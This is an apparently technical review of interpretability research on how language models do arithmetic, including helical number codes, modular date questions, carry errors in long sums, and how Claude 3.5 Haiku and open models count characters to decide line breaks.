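Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar waves in three models with no extra training on arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The problems used numbers from 0 to 99, and the models solved 81, 77 and 98 percent of them. In GPT-J's residual stream, the vectors for numbers contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, along with a direction on which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost in a straight line. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100 and fitted the vector for each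 number *a* with

$$h_a = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\,\right]^{\top}$$

where the matrix C places these nine terms in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, turning as they advance. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for the version with four circles. On it, 17 has position 1 on the circle of period 2, position 2 on the circle of period 5, 7 on the circle of period 10, and 17 on the circle of period 100.

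One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on one problem and replace the activation at the first number's token with the helical fit of another number's activation. The test measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer to the problem with that other number in first place.

| Replacement for the number's activation | Largest rise in logit at any layer |
|---|---|
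| The full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Nine principal components capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can, but the helix did better because it kept the parts that matter for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had almost no effect, so the formula is unlikely to be flexible enough to fit any data. The original helix did worse than the principal components when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, so the representation of a number must contain more than the helix.

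At the final token, where the answer appears, a helix for the sum a + b worked better than 27 principal components at some layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J, bring the helices of the two numbers to this token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. When the researchers held all but about 1 percent of the neurons at their average values, the model still solved 80 percent of the problems.

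Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, which researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. Their experiments support this only in part. They show that a helix for the sum appears and that later layers use it, but both findings would also fit the pizza algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that produces the helix. In Llama, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, which they attribute to a different type of MLP layer.

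"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also suggests why a model would use circles when the numbers already lie almost on a line. A line fits GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers by their positions on it solved fewer than 20 percent of problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80 percent. Tiny errors in position on the line are enough to confuse 67 with 68, but those two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. More than 70 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, as one would expect if the circles with short periods are accurate and the error is in the model's estimate of the answer's size.

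### Simple rules and lookup features

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They plotted the activations of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B and other models against the two numbers in each problem. Many of the influential neurons followed simple patterns, with some firing when the answer fell within a certain range and others when a number or the answer left a certain remainder after division. Each neuron raised the scores of answers that fitted its pattern. For 36 + 59, if one neuron favored answers from 90 to 99 and another favored answers ending in 5, only 95 would get a higher score from both. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem hurt accuracy on that problem more than switching off the same number of others. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because no neuron or small group carries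 out a general method of addition.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their attribution graph has two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for answers ending in 5. The researchers call this a lookup feature because it works like one entry in a memorized addition table. The correct answer depends on both paths. The estimate of 92 is wrong, but it is closer to 95 than to 85, which is enough to pick out the correct answer among the numbers that end in 5.

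The same lookup feature was active in text without any written sum, such as a table whose next entry depended on adding two earlier ones. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the one, but the graph showed no such procedure.

### From August to February

Questions about weekdays and months add another step, because a count that passes the end of the cycle has to return to the start. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies whether Llama 3.1 8B uses rotation, a lookup table or ordinary addition to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The questions cover months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain addition of numbers up to 100.

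The model's mistakes are already evidence against rotation. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55 percent when it fell after December. With rotation, the step from December to January would be like any other. Accuracy dropped similarly for hours (from 100 to 61 percent) and weekdays (from 95 to 65 percent).

To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. The method begins with a proposed algorithm, written as a few variables and the rules that connect them. Here the variables are the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The search then looks for a small subspace of the residual stream that plays the part of one variable. If *h* is the activation on the original prompt and *h′* the activation on a second prompt, patching the subspace gives

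$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R\,(R^{\top}h' - R^{\top}h)$$

The columns of the matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The formula replaces the activation's coordinates along those vectors and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose the original question is what month comes two months after April, and the second is what month comes six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month, patching it should change the model's answer to December, two months after October. Training adjusts R to make the model's answers match such predictions as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on another 512.

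The subspaces had at most 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. At the final token, the results changed sharply at the MLP in layer 18 of 32. The table gives the share of test pairs for which patching produced the predicted answer.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP layer | Amount added, before the MLP layer | Answer, after the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
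| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Patching the starting month became about 80 points less accurate after this layer, which suggests that the layer combines the two inputs. In plain addition, the inputs were harder to separate even before this layer.

Circular probes found a circle for the starting month at that month's token throughout the model. At the final token, they did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The answer was already available for patching by layer 18, so the model does not seem to produce it by moving around the circle of months.

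A search that optimizes for a chosen effect can find directions that steer a model but that the model doesn't normally use. Patching between tasks is a better check, because Feucht and colleagues had trained the subspaces for each task separately. They inserted activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, using the subspaces for both tasks. The model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if the count restarts after 12. Its accuracy on these patches was about as high as on ordinary month questions. In the other direction, inserting activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14.

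Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but patching their representations into addition problems produced 9 and 21, so the model still distinguishes the two sums at this stage. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, the patch still recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, it might compute 30 but fail to convert it to June.

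These patches sometimes produced a number that was too large by exactly 100, so August plus six came out as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the month questions never require the model to represent hundreds, so the activations may not specify the hundreds digit. The weekday results were less consistent. Patching weekdays into addition gave sums that were too high by four, as if Monday were 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, and they did not analyze how later layers turn 14 into February.

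### Twenty-eight neurons

The representation of the sum has the same periodic structure that earlier research had found for numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which is the natural period of a week, a year or a day. Using the same probes, they also found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

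Next, the researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 that wrote mainly into the subspace for the sum. Only 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer, passed their threshold. All but one of the neurons that passed the corresponding threshold for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. The researchers then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to zero.

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
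|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons still leaves accuracy well above guessing, so other parts of the model must also contribute. When the researchers kept only these neurons, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers. They suspect their threshold missed some neurons with long periods, which would help determine the size of the sum.

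The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron in the group for period 10 has similar activations for sums of 4, 14 and 24, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane that holds the sine and cosine for that period. Each neuron contributes an arrow with a fixed direction in its group's plane. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses the arrow. The arrows in each plane add up to an arrow that points at the angle for the arithmetic sum, as in a population vector.

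One example is the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. The table shows the angles for the two numbers and their sum, with a full turn subtracted where necessary.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° |

When Feucht and colleagues plotted the real neurons for this question, the arrows in each of these four planes added up to a vector pointing roughly at the angle in the last column. The four angles fit 2, 22, 42 and 62. Those numbers are far apart on a circle with period 50, so the slower waves can identify 22 as the right one. The model then converts 22 into 22:00.

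Six neurons produce the arrow for period 5, far fewer than the hundred or so per frequency that approximate an integral in the networks of Yip and colleagues. Less precision is enough here because, with only five possible remainders, the arrow can be up to 36 degrees off and still be closest to the correct one. The activations are graded, although the quantity they encode in this plane has only five values.

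Each neuron in Llama's gated MLP layers takes two readings of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. One neuron's first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The trigonometric identity behind the clock algorithm requires multiplying functions of the two inputs. But Feucht and colleagues do not derive the activations from that identity, and in plain addition all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both readings.

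The two neurons with period 2 help the model distinguish neighboring answers. Setting both to zero made the model assign more probability to answers one step too high or too low. This supports the idea that slower waves give a rough estimate and fast waves make it more precise.

The researchers also tried to control the answer through the waves alone. For "four months after March," where the sum is 7, they set the angles to those for 6 and expected June. On average this worked in all four tasks, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts, and steering "three months after January" mostly failed. A footnote in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete." Steering shows that the planes can control the answer, but at natural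 strength the rest of the residual stream seems able to override them. The neurons still matter at their normal activations, as the removal experiments show.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement may come from describing similar neurons in different ways. In the kind of plot that Nikankin and colleagues used, a neuron with a period of 10 would look like a rule for answers with a certain last digit, and part of a wave with a period of 100 would look like a rule for a range. The gated neuron that responds to a multiple of five and a remainder of 1 resembles a lookup feature because it is most active for one combination of endings. A sparse dictionary is likely to produce such descriptions because it favors features that are active on few inputs and would tend to divide a wave into pieces.

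The accounts also both describe models combining precise information about remainders with rougher information about size. Zhou and colleagues found these two kinds of information in high- and low-frequency waves, and Lindsey and colleagues found them in two paths through a graph.

Some differences between the two accounts are substantive. If neurons act as separate rules, removing one should mainly weaken the answers it favors. If their outputs add up to one vector, removing one should rotate that vector, and the model may then favor an answer that none of the remaining neurons prefers alone. The test with the two parity neurons does not distinguish these cases, since both predict more answers with the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues also emphasize neurons that raise the scores of answers directly, whereas the neurons in layer 18 write a sum that later layers must still convert. Both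 kinds could exist in one model, much as GPT-J's middle layers build the sum and its later layers read it.

The evidence is strongest that Llama 3.1 8B uses one addition mechanism for several tasks and that the outputs of its neurons sum to a periodic code. The evidence is weaker on how the neurons get the right activations, which is where the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a table of memorized combinations would differ.

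### Waves that the model may not use

Finding waves is much easier than showing that a model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text.

A peak at period 10 means that the average vectors for numbers with different last digits differ, but it does not limit how much the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary. Suppose a model represents each number by its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits, so that 17 lies at 7 + B. If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 lie close together, and a probe can easily recognize them. If B is 1, 17 lies at 8, as does the number 8 itself, and the groups overlap. The peak has the same height in both cases. Fu and colleagues use this construction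 to prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder.

They then trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer and close to 0 on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, even though the LSTM had the higher peak. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random in proportion to its overall frequency, the transformer kept its peaks but the probes did no better than guessing. Exchanging the numbers between passages, which broke their connection to the surrounding words, lowered the score to 29. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, lowered it from 85 to 72.

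Models trained only on addition could also develop readable waves, depending on how the numbers were split into tokens. When nine-digit numbers were split into blocks of three digits, each block of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from the models almost perfectly. When each number fit into one token, the results varied with the random seed and the optimizer. Writing the numbers in base 15 led to periods of 3, 5 and 15. The periods in Llama therefore probably result from decimal notation and how numbers are split in text, rather than from a requirement of addition itself.

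A model may not use a remainder that can be read from its activations, and models differ in how much of the answer their Fourier features carry. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer in Gemma 4 12B. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered 23 percent of the effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched at layer 43 of 48, so Gemma may rely more on Fourier features in earlier layers.

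Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. Thirteen of the 22 directions barely affected the digit it was about to write. When two answers had the same first digit, replacing the number in these directions changed the second digit to the intended one in 78 percent of cases, so the model had evidently computed more of the answer than it needed for the next token. The directions differed between text and images. For the same operation, a subspace learned from one recovered 53 percent of the effect on the other, and 91 percent after a single rotation and rescaling. A quantity can therefore keep its geometry while its directions change, and a probe or patch that uses fixed directions would miss much of what the two representations share.

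A shape may also belong to a different quantity from the one a researcher probes. In 23 × 17, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7, so a probe for the last digit might find the geometry of that product. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the same three models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They fitted several shapes to each quantity at the final token, removed the directions of related quantities, and fitted the shapes again. In 81 percent of 1,330 cases, they judged that the shape came from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed all their tests, which also required that the quantity be readable, the evidence for its shape be strong, and removing the shape's directions affect the answer.

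The 81 percent figure is hard to interpret because a shape counted as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it grew after the removal, so any loss of evidence counted against it. The cases also overlap, since the same quantity appears at several layers and under three ways of preparing the data. Shapes from related quantities affected the answer in 42 percent of cases, and the others did in 41 percent. Kumar and colleagues found support for the helix, though usually in a version whose radius changes with the number. Removing the shape's directions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 12.6 points for removing all the directions that the probe used.

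### Errors near a carry

Longer sums offer another way to test for a graded quantity. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B problems with three ten-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it has to know what the columns further right will carry. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of those columns, starting with the nearest, then

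$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

and the carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. At the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds it down. This would make errors common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, as they found. The best fit, with an R² of 0.80, had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would choose the wrong carry about 16 percent of the time when Φ is 1.95, and almost never when it is 1.51.

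The error pattern alone does not establish a graded code, because a model that used only the next one or two columns would also fail near whole numbers, where distant columns decide the carry. The researchers therefore moved final-layer activations along the line between the average activation for one carry and the average for the next. This changed the output digit, and activations that had led to errors switched after smaller movements than those that had led to correct answers. The result fits their account, but one would expect something similar near the border between any two output tokens.

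Another intervention used probes to read the column sum and Φ from the final layer, then corrected digits that disagreed with both. This raised accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a separate test, accuracy was 96.0 percent with the probe's column sum and the true carry, and 90.5 percent with the true column sum and the probe's carry. The final layer thus has accurate information about the column, and most of the errors come from the carry.

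This account does not extend to multiplication in a simple way. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on about 17,000 products and found that errors did not cluster near whole values of Φ. But in Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7 percent of wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. A separate representation of parity that stays intact when the rest of the calculation fails would explain this. But the study examined only the models' answers, and the pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models tested and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and a small Gemma model. Those last two models solved fewer than 30 percent of the problems, so their errors may include too many guesses to reveal a parity code like the one in the larger Llama.

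## Interventions on character counting in a language model

Emails, source code and court rulings often limit the number of characters per line, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. This requires a character count, which, unlike the numbers in an arithmetic prompt, no token contains. The model also receives each token as an arbitrary identifier, with no indication of its length. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem, from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to start a new line.

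### The task

The main example is a sentence about engineers choosing a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. So far, the third line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum." Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin," which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the model should predict the word instead.

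The model also has to infer the line width, and each finished line only sets bounds on it. The first line shows that 49 characters fit and 53 do not, since the next word, "the," would otherwise have gone on the same line. The second line doesn't narrow this range, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52 characters. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79 here.

To test Haiku systematically, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

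### The count on its curve

After the model's second layer, a linear probe predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe can still do well on such a curve if the position along one direction rises fairly steadily with the count, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

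The ten dictionary features that cover this curve have overlapping ranges. At "called," where the count is 42, two features are active, one for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65. Interpolating between the two or three features active at a given count reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Setting it to zero at one early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The researchers then patched the aluminum prompt in three neighboring early layers, replacing its activations in the subspace with the average activations for other character counts, and adjusted the token before "called" to match. Changing only these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.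 Because the averages came from real text with those counts, the patch moved the activation along the curve to values that later layers normally receive.

The character count is also a better candidate for a graded code than the days of the week, which form seven separate clusters. After the second layer, 150 probes, one for each count, had a typical error of 5 characters, so the activations for neighboring counts must overlap considerably.

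### How attention heads build the curve

The model's token embeddings already carry information about token length. The average embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle with a ripple. Attention heads then have to add up the lengths of all the tokens in the line.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to do this. The head begins by giving all its attention to the last newline token, from which it copies nothing. Each later token in the line takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the newline. From each of these tokens, the head copies a vector in a fixed direction u, with a length proportional to the token's number of characters ℓ. After n tokens, the output is

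$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha\,\ell_j\,u=\alpha\,c\,u$$

where c is the character count. The output moves along a straight line as the count grows. The method fails after 1/α tokens, when the newline has no attention left to give.

The heads in Haiku's first layer use a rougher version. Each head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The number of tokens before this change differs from head to head. One head makes the change after about four tokens:

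| What the head attends to | Counts it favors | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Other tokens of average length | About 40 | |
| Other tokens, mostly under 4 characters | 10 to 35 | Above 40 |
| Other tokens, mostly 5 characters or more | Above 40 | 10 to 35 |

If the head is still attending to the newline, the line has at most about three tokens, or some 15 characters. If it has stopped, the line has about eight tokens, or 40 characters at roughly five per token, including spaces. The head then corrects the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are short or long. When it divides its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output lies between the two estimates. In the aluminum prompt, "called" is the eighth token if each word, the number and the comma are one token each. The head would start from 40 and move the estimate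 up toward the true count of 42, since these tokens average slightly over five characters.

The output of each of these first-layer heads lies almost on a single line, and only their sum is curved. Suppose one head's output moves from 0 to 1 along its line as the count goes from 0 to 20, and then stops. A second head's output moves from 0 to 1 along a perpendicular line as the count goes from 20 to 40. Their sum moves parallel to the first line, then turns a corner and moves parallel to the second. More heads with overlapping ranges would round off the corners. A layer of ReLU neurons builds a curved function in much the same way.

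Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The second-layer heads estimate length from tokens in a similar way, but they also take the first layer's estimate as input, so their individual outputs are already curved. They sharpen the representation, making neighboring counts easier to tell apart.

Gurnee and colleagues left MLP layers out of this part of the analysis because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much. Their account therefore covers most but not all of the computation. It also describes averages over many prompts, and they did not build a replacement from the simplified heads to test how well it would predict line breaks.

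### Comparing the count with the line width

The model must also compute how close the current character count is to the line width. At each newline token, it represents the length of the line that just ended, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. A later attention head, called a boundary head, compares the two.

An attention head computes how strongly to attend to an earlier token by multiplying the current token's activation by one matrix and the earlier token's activation by another, then taking the dot product of the results. In the residual stream, the vector for a count is most similar to the vector for the same line width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's matrices, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. Another head chosen at random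 from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A boundary head rotates one curve against the other so that it attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. For example, a head with an offset of 7 would attend strongly from "called," at 42 characters, to the newline that ended the 49-character line. The same head works for every line width because it responds to the difference between the width and the character count. This requires a curve that a single matrix can shift along itself, such as one made of Fourier features. Fourier curves closely fit Haiku's, explaining at most 10 percent less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

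A single boundary head gives an ambiguous answer, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Haiku has several such heads, usually in groups of about three with different offsets. In the group that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the heads' outputs change most over different ranges:

| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
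| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output again lies almost along one line, and the sum of their outputs is a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two dimensions hold 92 percent of the variance. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist to produce the curvature, which gives the theory some support.

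They repeated both interventions on this two-dimensional subspace. As before, removing it had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Changing the number of characters remaining at the end of the aluminum prompt also changed the model's prediction of a line break. The evidence for this step is particularly strong because the weights show what the heads compare, the attention patterns on real text are consistent with this, and changing the result of the comparison changes the model's output.

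### Deciding whether the next word fits

To decide whether to break a line, the model needs the length of the next word as well as the remaining space. Eight characters leave room for "tin" but not for "aluminum," because the space before the word also counts. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is active when the next word would make the line too long. Its two main inputs are a feature for the approaching end of the line and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum." Other features are active when the next word just fits, and they make a line break less likely.

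Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90 percent of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each next-token length, both from 1 to 15. The two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This makes them easy to compare, because if remaining space is plotted on the horizontal axis and token length on the vertical axis, a diagonal line separates the tokens that fit from those that don't. If both quantities increased along the same direction, the activations would represent only their total, and a nine-character word with eight characters left would look the same as an eight-character word with nine left.

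In the model's activation space, a plane replaces the diagonal. The researchers found this plane from the averages and tested it on individual tokens in real data. Given one position before a line break and one elsewhere, the plane ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and others arise because the model may predict a different next word from the one in the text.

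The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the earlier ones. The plane shows that the information is available in a convenient form, but the researchers did not intervene on the plane itself. They also say that the full decision must be more complicated, since a word may consist of several tokens. They rejected one plausible alternative, that the model gives the line break the probability of every word that is too long to fit. When they compared the model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, the probabilities differed too much for such a simple transfer.

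### Misleading the counting heads

If the account of the counting heads is right, drawing their attention away from the newline should disrupt the count. The researchers looked for text that does this and found the string "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark sections in a list of changes to a file. In such a list, a line's content may begin after the marker, so it can make sense to count from there.

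They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before. The string also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the most likely token. A few had a much larger effect, and most of those were also symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". The strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is a correlation, and an unusual string could also affect the model in other ways. Still, they found this error by studying the behavior of particular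 heads, and it would have been hard to foresee otherwise.

### What the study leaves unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one line width. It might use the length of the longest line so far, or an average weighted toward recent lines. The choice matters in the aluminum prompt, where the two finished lines have different lengths and the longer one is closer to the true limit. The model seems to measure finished lines in a similar way to the current line, but with a partly different set of heads.

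The researchers also did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its count, documents whose line width changes, or several likely next words of different lengths. They found the main quantities with dictionary features after trying probes without success. They relied on the features alone to explain the choice of the next word, such as "aluminum," and gave no geometric description of it.

The same count may serve other purposes. If a line ends with six characters to spare, for example, the next word was probably too long to fit there, which helps the model predict that word. The researchers found a family of features for how early the previous line ended, and curves with a similar shape for the row and column numbers of tables.

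### Earlier work on token position

Counting tokens is simpler than counting characters, and researchers found curved codes for it earlier. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position in the prompt, from a table of 1,024 vectors. Yedidia (2023) showed in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* that, in the smallest GPT-2 model, these vectors form a helix in three dimensions that explain about 90 percent of their variance. A human designer might have put them on a straight line, since a position is only one number. Eight of nine GPT-2 models had a clear helix.

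Yedidia could not explain the helix. Readers of the post suggested that a helix lets an attention head use one rotation to look back a fixed number of tokens, and that it fits a long curve into a small space. Gurnee and colleagues later gave similar reasons for the curve of character counts. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Stable lengths may suit a model that rescales its activations before each layer.

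Most newer models have no such table. They use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that an attention head compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. The attention patterns of these models still depend on absolute position, even though the rotations affect the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) traced this dependence to two sources in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*

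One source of the dependence on position is the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head's attention always adds up to 1, so later tokens divide it among more candidates. A head that attended equally to every available token would give the first token a tenth of its attention at the tenth position and a hundredth at the hundredth. At the first five positions, where the dependence was strongest, Ruscio and colleagues attribute 80 percent of it to this rule in a Qwen model, 62 percent in a Llama model and 49 percent in a Mistral model. These shares assume that the contributions of the two sources add up.

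The other source is the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is, and later heads can read it as a fixed reference. In the Llama model, replacing the starting vector of the marker that opens the text removed 40 percent of the residual stream's contribution at early positions. Haiku's counting heads similarly rely on how much attention a fixed token loses as more tokens follow it, but that token is the last newline, so the count restarts with each line.

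### Replications on open models

Anthropic does not release Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the character count in models that anyone can download. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and tested five model families. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break where one was due, and how well a linear probe could read the count at the best layer.

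| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R² of probe | Layer of best probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not given | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |

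The main finding about representation held in the stronger models, where the average activations for successive counts formed a smooth curve. In Llama and Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder features peaked at counts across almost the whole line, and the selected features reproduced most of the curve.

A model's size did not determine whether it could predict line breaks. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 63.8 percent for the much smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more, particularly the amount of wrapped text in it, but they did not train models to test this.

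Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to behavior. The count was slightly easier to read from Pythia 160M than from Pythia 410M, although the smaller model predicted far fewer line breaks. A linear probe did badly on Gemma 3 4B, even though models in that family do the task well.

Some details differed from those in Haiku. The best layer for the probe was never among the first two, and three dimensions usually held over 93 percent of the variance, whereas Haiku's curve needed six for 95 percent. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers used only one line width. If every line has 150 characters, the count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150, so a probe for one can read the other equally well. In the three strongest models for which the researchers measured it, the curve made about one turn per 155 characters, which is close to the line width. Only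 a test with other widths could show whether this turn depends on the count itself or on how full the line is.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used widths from 30 to 80 characters in a partial replication on Gemma 3 4B. They too found the curve late in the model. In early layers, the averages lay almost on a line, with the higher counts bunched together at one end. A clear spiral appeared only at layers 18 to 22 of 34, but the subspace had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5. This may be partly because an early change has more layers in which to spread, but an intervention evidently does not always have the most effect where the curve is clearest.

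Of the eight transcoder features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven each followed the tuning curve of a single MLP neuron. These neurons resemble the curve detectors in image models. Switching off the neurons made line-break predictions only slightly less accurate, as one would expect if many parts of the model contribute to those predictions.

Neither replication examined the attention heads that build the count or compare it with the line width. The evidence for those steps, which explain how the model produces and uses the curve, still comes only from Haiku.

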